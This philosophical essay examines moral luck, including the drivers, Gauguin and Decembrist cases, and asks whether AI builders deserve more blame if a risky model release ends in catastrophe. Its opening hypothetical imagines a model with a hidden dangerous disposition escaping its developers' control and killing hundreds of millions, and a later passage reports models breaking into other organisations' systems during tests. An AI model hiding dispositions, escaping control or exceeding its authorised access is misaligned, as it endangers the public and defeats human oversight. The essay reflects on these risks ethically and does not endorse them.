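# Moral luck and the judgment of those who build transformative AI

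## Moral luck and the question about AI's builders

Moral luck occurs when something outside a person's control changes the moral judgment they deserve. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel started the modern philosophical debate with a pair of papers in the 1970s. Williams later recalled that he had expected the phrase to sound like an oxymoron, since many people think morality is the one thing luck cannot affect. Philosophers have mostly argued about moral luck using small cases, such as drivers, would-be murderers, and a painter who leaves his family. The same problem arises on a much larger scale for the people now building advanced AI. They are taking a risk whose result nobody knows, and it is unclear whether the blame they deserve depends on that result.

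Suppose an AI laboratory has just finished training a model more capable than any before it. The laboratory's tests turn up nothing alarming. Its safety team reports that the tests could miss a dangerous disposition, and that nobody can defensibly estimate the chance that the model has one. The executives read the report, argue about it for a week and release the model.

In the benign future the model has no such disposition. Medical research speeds up, people grow richer, and twenty years later schoolchildren learn the executives' names. In the catastrophic future the model had the disposition all along. It escapes its developers' control, and hundreds of millions of people die. Until the release, nobody at the laboratory could have noticed any difference between the two futures. People made the same arguments in meetings, out of the same mixture of ambition and public spirit. Do the executives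 deserve a harsher verdict in the catastrophic future?

A survivor would probably find it obscene to hear that the executives were no guiltier than their celebrated counterparts in the other future. Yet it is hard to name a choice the executives made in one future but not the other.

### The control principle

That difficulty comes from the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states that people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. It follows that if two people differ only in ways that neither of them could control, they deserve the same moral assessment. This rules out judging the laboratory's executives more harshly in the catastrophic future than in the benign one, because the only thing that separates the executives in the two futures is a fact about the model that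 they had no way of finding out.

Both claims look close to obvious. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, your urge to blame her disappears. Or two drivers might follow every rule of the road and take every precaution, but one of them hits and kills a dog that runs out in front of the car. That driver will feel worse, but hardly anyone would say that he or she deserves a worse moral assessment. Immanuel Kant gave a famous early version of the principle when he wrote that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel, with its full worth in itself.

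Nobody has to learn the principle from philosophers, either. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) observed that physical force, involuntary movement and ignorance of the circumstances all excuse people in ordinary life, and that all three involve a lack of control. He denied that the principle is just a generalisation from such cases, which a few counter-examples could refute. He argued that when someone points out a new way in which a person lacked control, people see that as relevant too.

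Yet people routinely violate this principle. They blame a murderer more than a gunman who missed because his intended victim tripped, although neither man controlled whether his victim stayed upright. Philosophers disagree about whether the habit or the principle is mistaken.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel identified four ways luck affects moral judgment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, later writers coined some of the labels now used for them.

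- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, such as whether the gunman's victim trips.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person has to face: a man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 might, had he stayed, have become an officer in a concentration camp.
- Constitutive luck is luck in a person's inclinations, capacities and temperament, such as a streak of envy or cowardice.
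- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determined what a person does, which is in essence the old problem of free will.

All four kinds of luck bear on people who work in AI. A gifted programmer born in 1920 never had the chance to release a dangerous model or to refuse to release one. But in the story of the two futures, the same people, with the same character and history, make the same choice in the same circumstances, and only the result differs. So the question about AI's builders, in the form that matters here, is about resultant luck.

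Someone who says that the unlucky executives deserve no extra blame, because they didn't control the result, must explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to their ambition and their presence in the industry, which were also partly luck. Nagel thought that applying the control principle consistently to all four kinds of luck makes the area of genuine agency shrink "to an extensionless point", leaving nobody to praise or blame for anything, and he offered no solution.

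Nagel's closest examples of resultant luck to the AI case are political decisions under uncertainty. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian rebels, persuaded troops under their command to rise against Tsar Nicholas I. Nagel wrote that they would be heroes if they had won and set up a constitutional government, but because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments of the soldiers who followed them. He added that a person can state the verdict conditionally before the event. If the revolt fails, its leaders will answer for much useless suffering, and if it succeeds, the outcome will justify them. If he is right, we can ask how the result of AI development bears on the builders before we know what the result is. But he also thought that some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result can make them all right. A critic of the laboratory could accept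 everything Nagel says about the Decembrists and still hold that the release was too reckless for any result to justify, in the benign future as much as in the catastrophic one.

### Wrong acts, bad results, blameworthy people and useful blame

After a disaster, people who say the executives "are to blame" may mean any of several things. They may mean that releasing the model was wrong, or only that the executives caused a bad result. They may mean that the executives are blameworthy, which is a claim about how much blame they deserve. Or they may be urging everyone to blame the executives because of the good it would do, for instance by frightening other laboratories into taking more care.

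These judgments can differ even in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person certainly caused the explosion, but their ignorance puts their blameworthiness in doubt. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* describes a man who takes candy from a baby for his own amusement and throws it in the dirt, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He has saved the child's life but still deserves criticism for his selfishness. An engineer who approves an unsafe release because her employer has threatened her family does something wrong, but the threat removes much of the blame.

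Whether someone deserves blame is easily confused with whether blaming them would be useful, and some philosophers have deliberately joined the two questions. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is the same as asking where punishment or reward would work as a motive, and J. J. C. Smart defended a related view in 1961. R. Jay Wallace objected that blame is backward-looking and directed at the particular person who did wrong, whereas Schlick and Smart have to consider everyone the blame might influence. On their approach, it could even be right in exceptional cases to treat someone known to be innocent as blameworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that nearly all philosophers who study what a person must know to be responsible take the backward-looking view.

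AI makes the gap between deserved blame and useful blame unusually wide. Harsh penalties for a careful laboratory after a freak accident might do a great deal of good as an example to others and still be undeserved. If a reckless laboratory caused human extinction, blame would have no use, since nobody would be left to assign it or be deterred by it, but few people would conclude that the laboratory's staff deserved none.

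Blame may be inappropriate from a particular person even when it is deserved. In the catastrophic future, a surviving executive from a rival company who had been weeks away from releasing a similar model would be a poor accuser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) treats this as a matter of standing: hypocrisy counts against the person doing the blaming but doesn't change what the wrongdoer deserves. Similarly, in the benign future, the schoolchildren's admiration for the executives doesn't determine what the executives deserve.

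Most participants in the debate take the control principle to limit only judgments of blameworthiness. Neither side denies that the catastrophic future is incomparably worse than the benign one. Nagel distinguished judging a person from saying that it is bad that certain things happened.

### Right by the evidence, right by the facts

The question of whether the release was wrong is ambiguous, as a medical example from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. Mason (2013) discusses the example at length in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a doctor, has a patient called John with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. In fact, B is the cure.

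The right drug is B relative to the facts, but A, by a wide margin, relative to the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete cure is worth 10 points, relief is worth 8 and John's death counts as minus 1,000. Drug A then has an expected value of about 8, while drugs B and C, which each offer an even chance of a cure or death, have an expected value of minus 495. Jill knows that A is not the best drug for John, but Jackson argued that she should prescribe it anyway, and so do what she knows to be wrong relative to the facts.

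Fred Feldman considered a similar case and held instead that the doctor ought to give whichever drug would actually be best. Mason accepts Jackson's verdict but concedes that the example alone does not prove it. She also points out that people use "right" in both senses, depending on what they want to know. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug cures a patient, she may say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. John, who wants to know whether his doctor is sensible, may say that Jill was right to choose A.

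Derek Parfit distinguished these senses of "wrong" in *On What Matters*, along with another that depends on the agent's own beliefs. An executive who has convinced himself that the danger is negligible may act rightly relative to his beliefs but wrongly relative to the evidence he has.

Now suppose that Jill had prescribed B on a hunch and John had recovered completely. She would have done the right thing relative to the facts, but her colleagues would still have good reason to keep her away from patients. The laboratory's release in the benign future may be a similar success. Its executives had the same evidence in both futures, so if the release was wrong relative to the evidence in one, it was wrong relative to the evidence in the other. Whether it was right relative to the facts depends on the outcome. The remaining dispute is whether blameworthiness depends on the evidence alone or whether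 the deaths add to it.

Jill's position is simpler than the laboratory's in at least two ways. She knows roughly what her odds are, and she can ask John whether he wants to gamble. The laboratory's executives do not know their odds, and they expose billions of people to the risk without having asked them.

### The builders and their warnings

The builders are the researchers, engineers and executives who develop the most capable AI systems, and the people whose earlier work made those systems possible. Many of them are trying to build, or expect to build, transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more.

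Many of the people building transformative AI have said publicly that it could end very badly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers saw "a real risk" of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, that the number of signers had passed 1,300 by early September and that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. That same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *New warnings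 about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC7, says "no one knows" how reasonable it is to fear a catastrophe.

The warnings affect how much blame builders deserve. Someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has an excuse, but a builder who has signed a statement about the danger can no longer fully claim it. Such a builder can still offer other excuses. *Pacing the Frontier* states that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and a signer who keeps working can say that stopping would only have handed the work to someone less careful.

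## Two careless drivers: whether a worse result means more blame

Philosophers usually discuss resultant luck using an example of two drivers. Nagel imagined a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If he never has to stop suddenly, he gets home and thinks no more about it. If a child runs in front of him and the brakes fail, the child dies. We can treat these possibilities as two drivers who are equally negligent, neither of whom controls whether a child runs into the road. Nagel thought the first would have to blame himself "only slightly for the negligence itself", while the second would blame himself for a death.

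Nagel agreed that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own has nothing to reproach himself with, like the careful driver who hits a dog. The death seems to increase a driver's fault only if he was already partly at fault.

The same pattern holds for worse faults. A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement will blame himself far less than one who swerves into a group of pedestrians. In one of Nagel's examples, someone remembers that he has left a baby in the bath with the water running, and rushes upstairs. If the baby has drowned, he has done something awful, and if not, he has merely been careless. He already knows how careless he was, but how guilty he is depends on what he finds.

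Nagel wrote that if people can be blamed only for what they control, these verdicts look absurd, much like strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for harm whether or not they were at fault.

### Fault multiplied by harm

Nagel tried to explain the verdicts with a rule. He suggested that in cases of negligence and failed attempts, a person's culpability seems to be the product of the fault in the person's mind and the seriousness of the outcome.

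In an invented example, fault runs from 0 to 10 and seriousness from 0 to 100. Unchecked brakes count as a fault of 2, drunk driving counts as 6, and a death has a seriousness of 100. The negligent driver who kills a child scores 2 × 100 = 200. The faultless driver who kills a child scores 0 × 100 = 0, as Nagel wanted.

The negligent driver who meets nobody scores 2 × 0 = 0, although Nagel had just said that he is slightly to blame. The drunk driver on the empty pavement also scores zero, and so does a would-be murderer whose bullet hits a passing bird. Under the formula, taken literally, a failed assassin is no more to blame than someone who stayed at home. Nagel can hardly have meant that, and he said only that the pattern "seems to be" a product. He also admitted that the formula fits decisions under uncertainty badly, because the outcome can change the verdict from blame to praise.

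A better formula would count the fault in full even when there is no harm, and multiply it when there is. One version is fault × (1 + seriousness ÷ 50), which triples the blame when somebody dies. Adding harm to fault instead would blame the faultless driver for the child's death.

| Driver | Fault | Seriousness | Nagel's product | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, kills a child | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
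| Unchecked brakes, empty road | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unchecked brakes, kills a child | 2 | 100 | 200 | 6 |
| Drunk, empty pavement | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Drunk, kills a pedestrian | 6 | 100 | 600 | 18 |

The repaired formula matches what Nagel said about each driver, but the number 50 is arbitrary, and the comparison between drivers depends on it. With 50, the man who skipped a brake check and killed a child is exactly as blameworthy as the drunk who was lucky. Anyone who finds the lucky drunk worse must give harm less weight. Someone who thinks results make no difference to blame gives harm no weight, and then both drivers with unchecked brakes score 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sverdlik argued in 1988 that people who let results affect blame must provide a theory of how results affect it, and that it is not obvious they can.

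### Reasons to think the drivers equally to blame

Anyone who gives harm no weight has to account for the fact that one of these men killed a child and the other did not. Michael J. Zimmerman does this by separating the scope of a person's responsibility, meaning how many things he is responsible for, from its degree, meaning how much blame he deserves. The unlucky driver is responsible for one more thing, the child's death, but Zimmerman holds that both men deserve equal blame. Khoury, in *Moral Luck*, a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, quotes Zimmerman's summary: "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing".

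The distinction makes it coherent to deny that a worse result means more blame, but it doesn't prove that view correct. Someone could accept the distinction and still think that being responsible for more harms brings more blame. Zimmerman rules this out with the control principle.

Even if these two drivers are equally to blame, other drivers may deserve more blame or less. Placani and Broadhead (2021), in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, start from the intuition that, other things being equal, people are more blameworthy for imposing a greater risk. Threatening someone with a gun is worse than threatening them with a pillow. Suppose that a trip with unchecked brakes has a one in a million chance of killing somebody and a drunken trip has a one in ten thousand chance. The drunk driver has imposed a hundred times the risk, whether or not anyone happens to be on the pavement. Someone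 who denies that results affect blame can therefore still care a great deal about harm, provided the driver could have considered that harm before setting out.

Zimmerman went much further. In his example, George shoots Henry dead, while Georg never shoots Henrik, perhaps because Georg is too timid, or is deaf and didn't hear Henrik's insults. Zimmerman says that if Georg would freely have killed Henrik but for this luck, Georg is just as responsible as George. Georg did nothing, so he is not responsible for anything, but his moral record is equally bad.

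Khoury points out that for nearly any action, good or bad, each of us would have freely done it but for some factor outside our control. Everyone would then be as blameworthy and as praiseworthy as possible, which is hard to accept.

Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, illustrates the oddity with a married couple. Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would go to the nearest casino and gamble away the family's savings, but he still has his job and has no idea he would do this. His wife Jan learns it from an angel and blames him. Charles would find her anger baffling. He thinks gambling away one's savings is wrong, has never done it and doesn't plan to, so Jan has nothing to protest and he has nothing to apologise for. Hartman takes that as evidence that Charles isn't blameworthy.

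The example does not undermine the more modest claim about the two drivers, who both actually neglected their brakes. Most philosophers who write about moral luck make only the modest claim, accepting that circumstances and character can affect what people deserve but denying that results can.

David Enoch uses an example from outside ethics to argue that moral evaluation could be immune to luck in results. A basketball coach must decide who will take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge whether her choice was rational without knowing whether the shot went in, by asking how well she chose given the probabilities available to her. So at least one way of evaluating choices does not depend on luck in results.

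To show that it actually is, he asks why anyone would want such evaluations. He answers that we want to predict how people will behave, and that the quality of a person's choices predicts this better than the result does. This part is less convincing. Mitchell Berman has also reasoned from the function of holding people responsible, and reached a different verdict about results. And a driver who loses his licence for life the day after the accident is no less to blame, even though nobody needs to predict his driving any more.

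The coach example doesn't depend on the point about prediction, though. Anyone who thinks that results matter to blame but not to rationality needs to explain the difference. One possible answer is that we assess the coach's decision and also record the result, and that blame is partly a record of results.

A 2024 argument by Matt Talbert makes that answer harder to accept. It uses two cases from the philosopher Sara Bernstein. In the first, two assassins shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the second, the victim is hardier, and it takes both bullets to kill him. Whether each assassin contributes more to the death in the first case or the second depends on what causing something means. If it means transferring energy to it, each contributes more in the first case, because each delivered enough to kill. If it means making a difference, each contributes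 more in the second, because the victim would have lived if either assassin had not fired.

Talbert observes that switching from one of these theories of causation to the other would give you no reason to change your mind about how blameworthy the assassins are. So the size of a person's causal contribution seems irrelevant to blame. A death could add to someone's blame only through that person's causal connection to it, so Talbert concludes that if the connection is irrelevant, the death is too.

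This argument has a gap, because it may matter whether a person caused the death at all, even if it doesn't matter how much they contributed. An old puzzle from the philosophy of law helps to fill it. A man is about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons the water in his canteen, and a second enemy, who knows nothing about the poison, steals the canteen. The man dies of thirst. He never drank the poison, and the thief only took away water that would have killed him. Philosophers still disagree about which enemy caused his death, but we can decide how much to blame each of them without settling that question.

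### Reasons to think the unlucky driver deserves more

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, starts from people's feelings. People resent a driver who has killed someone more than an equally careless driver who has not. They feel guiltier when their own carelessness does harm. When making a decision, they feel that its consequences affect the moral quality of their choice. Moore thinks the best explanation is simply that people feel guiltier after causing harm because they are guiltier.

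Susan Wolf instead thinks the unlucky driver feels a mixture of guilt and agent-regret, Bernard Williams's name for the regret people have about what they themselves did. Agent-regret can be fitting without any fault, and the faultless driver who killed a child feels it strongly. She thinks the unlucky negligent driver's guilt should be as slight as the lucky driver's, and the rest of what he feels is agent-regret. She adds that he would show a virtue by taking responsibility for the consequences anyway, rather as a generous person gives more than justice requires.

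Wolf's explanation works better for the driver than for everyone else. Agent-regret is a feeling about one's own actions, so it cannot explain why the neighbours, who did nothing, judge the driver who killed a child more blameworthy than the one who got home safely. Defenders of equal blame need another explanation for the neighbours' judgment, for instance that people treat a bad result as evidence that the driver was more careless.

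Gardner (2012) raises a more basic objection in *Wrongdoing by Results*. Feeling guiltier does not make anyone guiltier, so Moore needs a further premise, that the extra guilt is appropriate. But anyone who calls the extra guilt appropriate is already saying that people who cause harm are more blameworthy, which is what Moore set out to show. Gardner compares this with arguing that something is true because we believe it, and that we believe it because it is true.

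Gardner also does not think emotions are more trustworthy than beliefs. He admits that, because he grew up in Glasgow in the 1970s, he might feel a flicker of unease at seeing two men embrace, although he believes there is nothing wrong with it. Thinking has corrected his belief without entirely removing the feeling. Extra guilt after an accident might be a similar leftover.

Gardner criticizes Moore but agrees with him that results matter. He thinks they matter first of all because they help determine which wrong a person has done, and only one of the two drivers has killed somebody. He also thinks that people who dismiss results must, without intending to, dismiss trying as well, which leaves nothing to judge. If there were no moral reason to save a drowning child, there would normally be no moral reason to try to save one.

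A defender of equal blame can accept most of this. The reason to check brakes is to avoid running over children, but it doesn't follow that the amount of blame depends on whether a child was run over. It could depend on how seriously the driver took that reason, and both drivers took it equally lightly.

Moore also attacks the control principle, which he thinks people confuse with something more sensible. Suppose two gunmen fire in the same way from the same distance. One hits his target, but an extraordinary gust of wind carries the other's bullet away. Nobody would ordinarily call the first man lucky, or say he wasn't in control of the killing, merely because he didn't control the weather. According to Moore, ordinary morality protects people from freak events, and philosophers have inflated this into protection from everything outside their control. This helps with the gunmen, but less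 clearly with the drivers, since a child running into the road is neither quite normal nor quite a freak event.

### Three assassins

Hartman gives the best-known recent argument for blaming the unlucky driver more. He argues against the popular middle position that luck in circumstances can affect blame but luck in results cannot. Moore had already attacked this position with the slogan "luck is luck", meaning that if luck is irrelevant anywhere, it is irrelevant everywhere. Hartman agrees with Moore's conclusion but finds the slogan useless because it only restates what the other side denies, so he offers an analogy instead.

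Three assassins have each accepted a contract and carefully planned a killing. Sneezy would have fired, but her allergies bring on a sneezing fit and she cannot. Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Bullseye fires and kills her victim.

Sneezy and Off-Target differ by luck in their circumstances, and Off-Target and Bullseye by luck in their results. Hartman finds three likenesses between the two pairs:

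- Luck separates the members of each pair, who are otherwise alike as agents. Sneezy would have done what Off-Target did, and Off-Target did what Bullseye did.
- All three have nearly the same thoughts and intentions, up to the last moment.
- What sets the worse-placed member of each pair apart, firing in one pair and killing in the other, depends on her own voluntary choice.

Hartman argues that someone in the middle position should agree that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy, since she actually tried to kill someone. If so, the sneezing fit affects blame. Given the similarities between the cases, he takes this as good evidence, though not proof, that the bird affects blame too, and that Bullseye is more blameworthy than Off-Target.

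The analogy is imperfect because Off-Target pulled the trigger and Sneezy did not, while Bullseye did nothing more than Off-Target did, if we leave out what happened to the bullet. Hartman anticipates this objection. He replies that the difference matters only if two people who freely perform the same action must deserve the same blame. He and his opponents disagree about exactly that, so his opponents need an argument for it, not merely an intuition.

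The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several responses from critics. Eduardo Rivera-López argues that we should tolerate moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible without it. He reasons that we could hardly attribute responsibility at all if we refused to let circumstances affect blame, but we can easily ignore results and judge what people did. Hartman replies that this argument assumes we should minimize moral luck, and that someone who accepts moral luck has no reason to grant that assumption.

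Dana Nelkin questions the first comparison. A person can believe that circumstances sometimes affect blame without believing that they always do, and Sneezy may well be just as blameworthy as Off-Target, since she took the job, made the plan and turned up with a gun. Luck in circumstances looks much more important in Nagel's example of the man who moved to Argentina and so never became a concentration camp officer. But that man never formed any murderous intention, and he and the officer differ in what they thought, wanted and did. Their case is therefore much less like that of Off-Target and Bullseye than the case of Sneezy and Off-Target is. Hartman's argument needs a pair that closely resembles the two shooters and also clearly differs in blame, and Nelkin doubts that he has one.

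Anna Nyman argues that the analogy is too weak even if Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy. Off-Target would presumably be more blameworthy because she decided to shoot and did. Bullseye decided and shot in the same way, so this cannot explain any difference in blame between Bullseye and Off-Target. Knowing that Sneezy and Off-Target differ in blame therefore helps little in deciding whether Off-Target and Bullseye do.

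Demirtas (2025), in *Drawing a Line*, defends the middle position more generally, arguing that other kinds of luck can affect what makes a person morally responsible, but the results of an action cannot. This seems to be the reply Hartman asked for. A different upbringing could have made the negligent driver more careful, and a different employer might have checked the brakes for him. But the child runs into the road too late to change how the driver prepared for the journey.

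Hartman has an explanation for why so many people think the drivers are equally guilty. He distinguishes a person's moral worth from their moral record. The two drivers are equally good or bad as people, but the one who killed a child has a worse record. Similarly, if two judges are equally corrupt but only one is ever offered a bribe, the judge who takes it has a worse record without being a worse person. Hartman says people notice that neither driver is a worse person and wrongly infer that neither is more blameworthy.

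Hartman's distinction is close to the reverse of Zimmerman's. Both agree that the unlucky driver is responsible for a death and that he is no worse a person than the lucky one. Zimmerman thinks his opponents wrongly infer that the unlucky driver is more to blame from the fact that he is responsible for more things. Hartman thinks his opponents see that the drivers are equal in character and wrongly conclude that they are equally to blame. Neither distinction can settle whether the death makes the driver deserve more blame, because each philosopher assumes an answer when he places blame on one side of his distinction.

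### When only wrongful risks count

Much of the resistance to moral luck comes from a sense that it is unfair, and Michael Otsuka tries to accept some moral luck without the unfairness. He borrows Ronald Dworkin's distinction, from his writing on economic justice, between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when a person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is all other luck. Many egalitarians would compensate someone who lost a house in an earthquake but not someone who gambled one away at a casino.

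Otsuka (2009), in *Moral Luck: Optional, Not Brute*, replaces the control principle with a weaker one: people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to have been entirely blameless. A careful driver who kills a dog has had bad brute luck and deserves no blame. A reckless driver chose to risk killing one. If he does, he may deserve more blame than an equally reckless driver who gets home safely, and he can't complain that this is unfair, because he could have avoided all blame by driving properly. Otsuka adds that a woman whose dog was killed could reasonably resent the driver more than a woman whose dog escaped could.

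Critics can say that her resentment is understandable without being justified, or that the dead dog only adds to the list of things the driver is responsible for. It is also unclear whether fairness covers the difference in blame, since both reckless drivers, including the one who got home, could have stayed out of the lottery altogether. Otsuka's principle explains why both are open to blame, but not yet why one should get more of it. In *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, Hartman argues that appeals to fairness cannot support a stable compromise that accepts some kinds of moral luck and rejects others.

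G. E. M. Anscombe had proposed a blunter rule in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). Under it, people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, get no credit for the good consequences of those actions, and are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions. She was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who held that people are responsible for all the consequences they foresee. She objected that his view would let someone who did something disgraceful escape responsibility for the results by arguing that he hadn't foreseen them.

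Under Anscombe's rule, people who act badly get no credit for the good results but are responsible for the bad ones. The man who took a baby's candy, not knowing it was poisoned, therefore earns no credit for saving the baby. If a dog then found the candy in the dirt, ate it and died, he would be responsible for the dog's death. Otsuka's view is more lenient towards wrongdoers and could excuse him, because he had no reason to suspect poison and the dog's death was not a risk he should have anticipated.

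More importantly, though, Anscombe and Otsuka agree that the result can count against a person only if the person was already in the wrong. Take two drivers whose brakes have the same one in a million chance of failing. One ignored a check that was due. The other had the brakes checked last week, but the mechanic missed a hidden crack. Each kills a child when the brakes fail. The first driver must answer for the death and the second has nothing to answer for, although the risk and the result were the same. To find out whether a death counts against a driver, we have to find out whether it was wrong to set off with those brakes, which we can't learn from what happened on the road.

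This makes blame depend heavily on whether a risk counts as wrongful or acceptable. Suppose that a brake check is due every twelve months, and two drivers each kill a child in an accident, one eleven months after his last check and the other thirteen months after his. Their conduct hardly differs, but the second driver is to blame for a death while the first is only unlucky. Otsuka can soften this by multiplying the fault by the harm, as in the repaired formula, so that a tiny fault brings only a little extra blame. Under Anscombe's rule, as she stated it, anyone who takes a wrongful risk is responsible for everything bad that follows, however small the fault.

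Nagel thought the Decembrists' decision to revolt could earn either praise or blame, depending on how it turned out. Anscombe's rule does not allow this. If the revolt was wrong to attempt, victory would have earned them no credit, and if it was right, they did not have to answer for what the Tsar did to their soldiers.

### What each side must give up

Anyone who says the two negligent drivers are equally to blame has to decide how much blame they deserve. If both deserve the severe blame we now give to the one who killed a child, so do millions of people who have put off a brake check. Khoury describes a philosophy student who has sometimes driven home a bit tipsy and never saw it as a serious stain on his character, yet condemns a drunk driver in the news for a fatal crash. Blaming every careless driver as severely as that one might be impossible to live with. Henning Jensen argued that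 such a strict standard of care would threaten people's ability to function as moral agents.

The alternative is to lower the blame, so that the driver who killed a child by neglecting his brakes deserves only the slight reproach that Nagel gave the driver who met nobody. Somebody would then have to tell the parents that this driver did something about as bad as what half their neighbours have done. People who hold this view can still call the death a catastrophe and say that the driver should feel awful and owes the family a great deal, but they can't say that the death makes him deserve more blame.

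Those who think the unlucky driver deserves more blame have to give up the idea that people who make the same choices, for the same reasons and with the same knowledge, deserve the same treatment. They must also accept that how much blame someone deserves can depend on strangers. If the child is still alive when the ambulance arrives, the driver's guilt may depend on which surgeon is on duty. He could know everything about his own conduct and still not know how blameworthy he is until he learns whether the child survived.

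The middle position avoids both the sweeping guilt that Zimmerman assigns and the dependence on the surgeon, but its defenders must say exactly where results begin. Sneezy's allergies stopped her a moment before she could fire. If she had sneezed a moment later, as her finger was tightening on the trigger, she might have fired and missed, and her luck would have been luck in results. If results begin once she pulls the trigger, the timing of the sneeze determines whether she deserves the blame of a would-be killer who shot and missed or the lesser blame of one who never fired. If they begin once she forms the intention, she deserves the same blame as Bullseye, even though Bullseye killed someone and she never fired.

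## Williams's Gauguin: whether success can justify a gamble afterwards

Everyone in the dispute about the two negligent drivers agrees that both men did wrong by neglecting their brakes. They disagree only about whether a death adds to the blame. Bernard Williams asked the more radical question of whether success can justify a choice that would otherwise be wrong. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, argues that the later debate has mostly followed Nagel's question about degrees of blame, and that Williams's argument has never fitted well into that debate. But anyone who expects cures for diseases to vindicate the release of a risky AI model is relying on something like Williams's answer.

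### A painter who cannot know whether he has the gift

The real Paul Gauguin left his wife and five children in 1885 to paint, and later moved to the South Seas, as Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* recounts. Williams kept the outline of this story but changed Gauguin's character to suit his argument. In the 1981 version of his essay *Moral Luck*, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, Gauguin cares about his family and knows that leaving may be grim for them. He leaves anyway because he thinks a different life will let him become a real painter. Nobody, including Gauguin, can tell beforehand whether he will succeed.

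Williams claims that only success can justify this choice. If Gauguin becomes a great painter, he has a basis for thinking that he was justified in leaving, but if he turns out to have no talent, he has no such basis and did the wrong thing. His motives and evidence on the day he leaves are the same in either case. Any justification he gets is retrospective, because it comes from how the project turns out.

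Someone who is glad of the paintings might look for a moral rule that would have permitted Gauguin to leave his family, and Williams considers three. The first permits great artists to leave, but Gauguin could not have relied on it when he left, because he didn't yet know whether he was one. The second permits anyone who is convinced of being a great artist to leave, which would excuse the stubborn and the deluded. The third permits only people who are reasonably convinced. Williams cannot see what would make such a conviction reasonable ("Should Gauguin consult professors of art?"), and he thinks this rule is, if anything, worse.

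The joke works because no professor could have vouched for paintings that Gauguin had not yet made, but it doesn't show that he had no evidence that he would succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if he had never painted anything and merely felt he had greatness in him, this would weigh heavily against his decision. Someone who has already painted ten promising canvases takes a better gamble than someone who has painted none, and we can judge this before either leaves. So a rule about evidence could at least rank such gambles, even if it could not settle which are permissible.

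Williams doesn't think adding up consequences helps either. A utilitarian can say that, on balance, it was better that Gauguin went, but this is a judgment about an event and leaves open whether he was justified in deciding to go. The utilitarian view also seems to imply that the more popular he became, the better his decision was.

### Two ways for the project to fail

Suppose that Gauguin is injured on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again. His family has suffered for nothing, but he will never find out whether he was wrong about himself. If he instead arrives safely, paints for twenty years and produces nothing of value, he learns that he was wrong.

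Williams calls luck extrinsic if it comes from outside the project, like the injury, and intrinsic if it belongs to the project itself, such as whether Gauguin has the talent. Gauguin needs good luck of both kinds to succeed, but only bad intrinsic luck would show that his choice was a mistake. What would prove him wrong, Williams writes, "would not just be that it failed, but that he failed". If the injury stops him, his choice is neither justified nor shown to be a mistake.

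Good luck can be extrinsic too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an eccentric critic who makes mediocre work by Gauguin seem meaningful. Presumably that kind of success would not justify Gauguin, though Williams never discusses it.

Gauguin's intrinsic luck lies almost entirely in himself, but Williams thinks intrinsic luck more often lies partly in other people. In Tolstoy's novel, Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and the affair fails because too much depends on it. Her project would have ended without failing if Vronsky had died in an accident, but it would have failed from within if he had killed himself. Anna's justification therefore depends on Vronsky as well as on her, much as an AI laboratory's justification would depend on the model it had trained.

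### Why the result should matter to Gauguin

People can be sorry about the result of most decisions and still stand by the choice. Someone who invests her savings prudently and loses money in a crash may conclude that she would invest the same way again. Williams thinks that standing by her decision means only that she finds nothing to learn from the case and would decide similarly next time. This makes sense for decisions that recur.

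Gauguin's decision is a one-off. If it succeeds, painting will give his life much of its meaning, and he will look back on the decision as the painter it allowed him to become. Williams argues that he could not then regret the choice more deeply than he welcomes its outcome. If he fails and finds nothing else to live for, he will regret the decision itself most deeply. In this sense, success justifies the choice for him.

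John Rawls had advised people to act so that they never need to blame themselves, however things turn out. Williams replied that nobody can be sure of doing this, because the choices people make now help shape who they will be when they later judge those choices.

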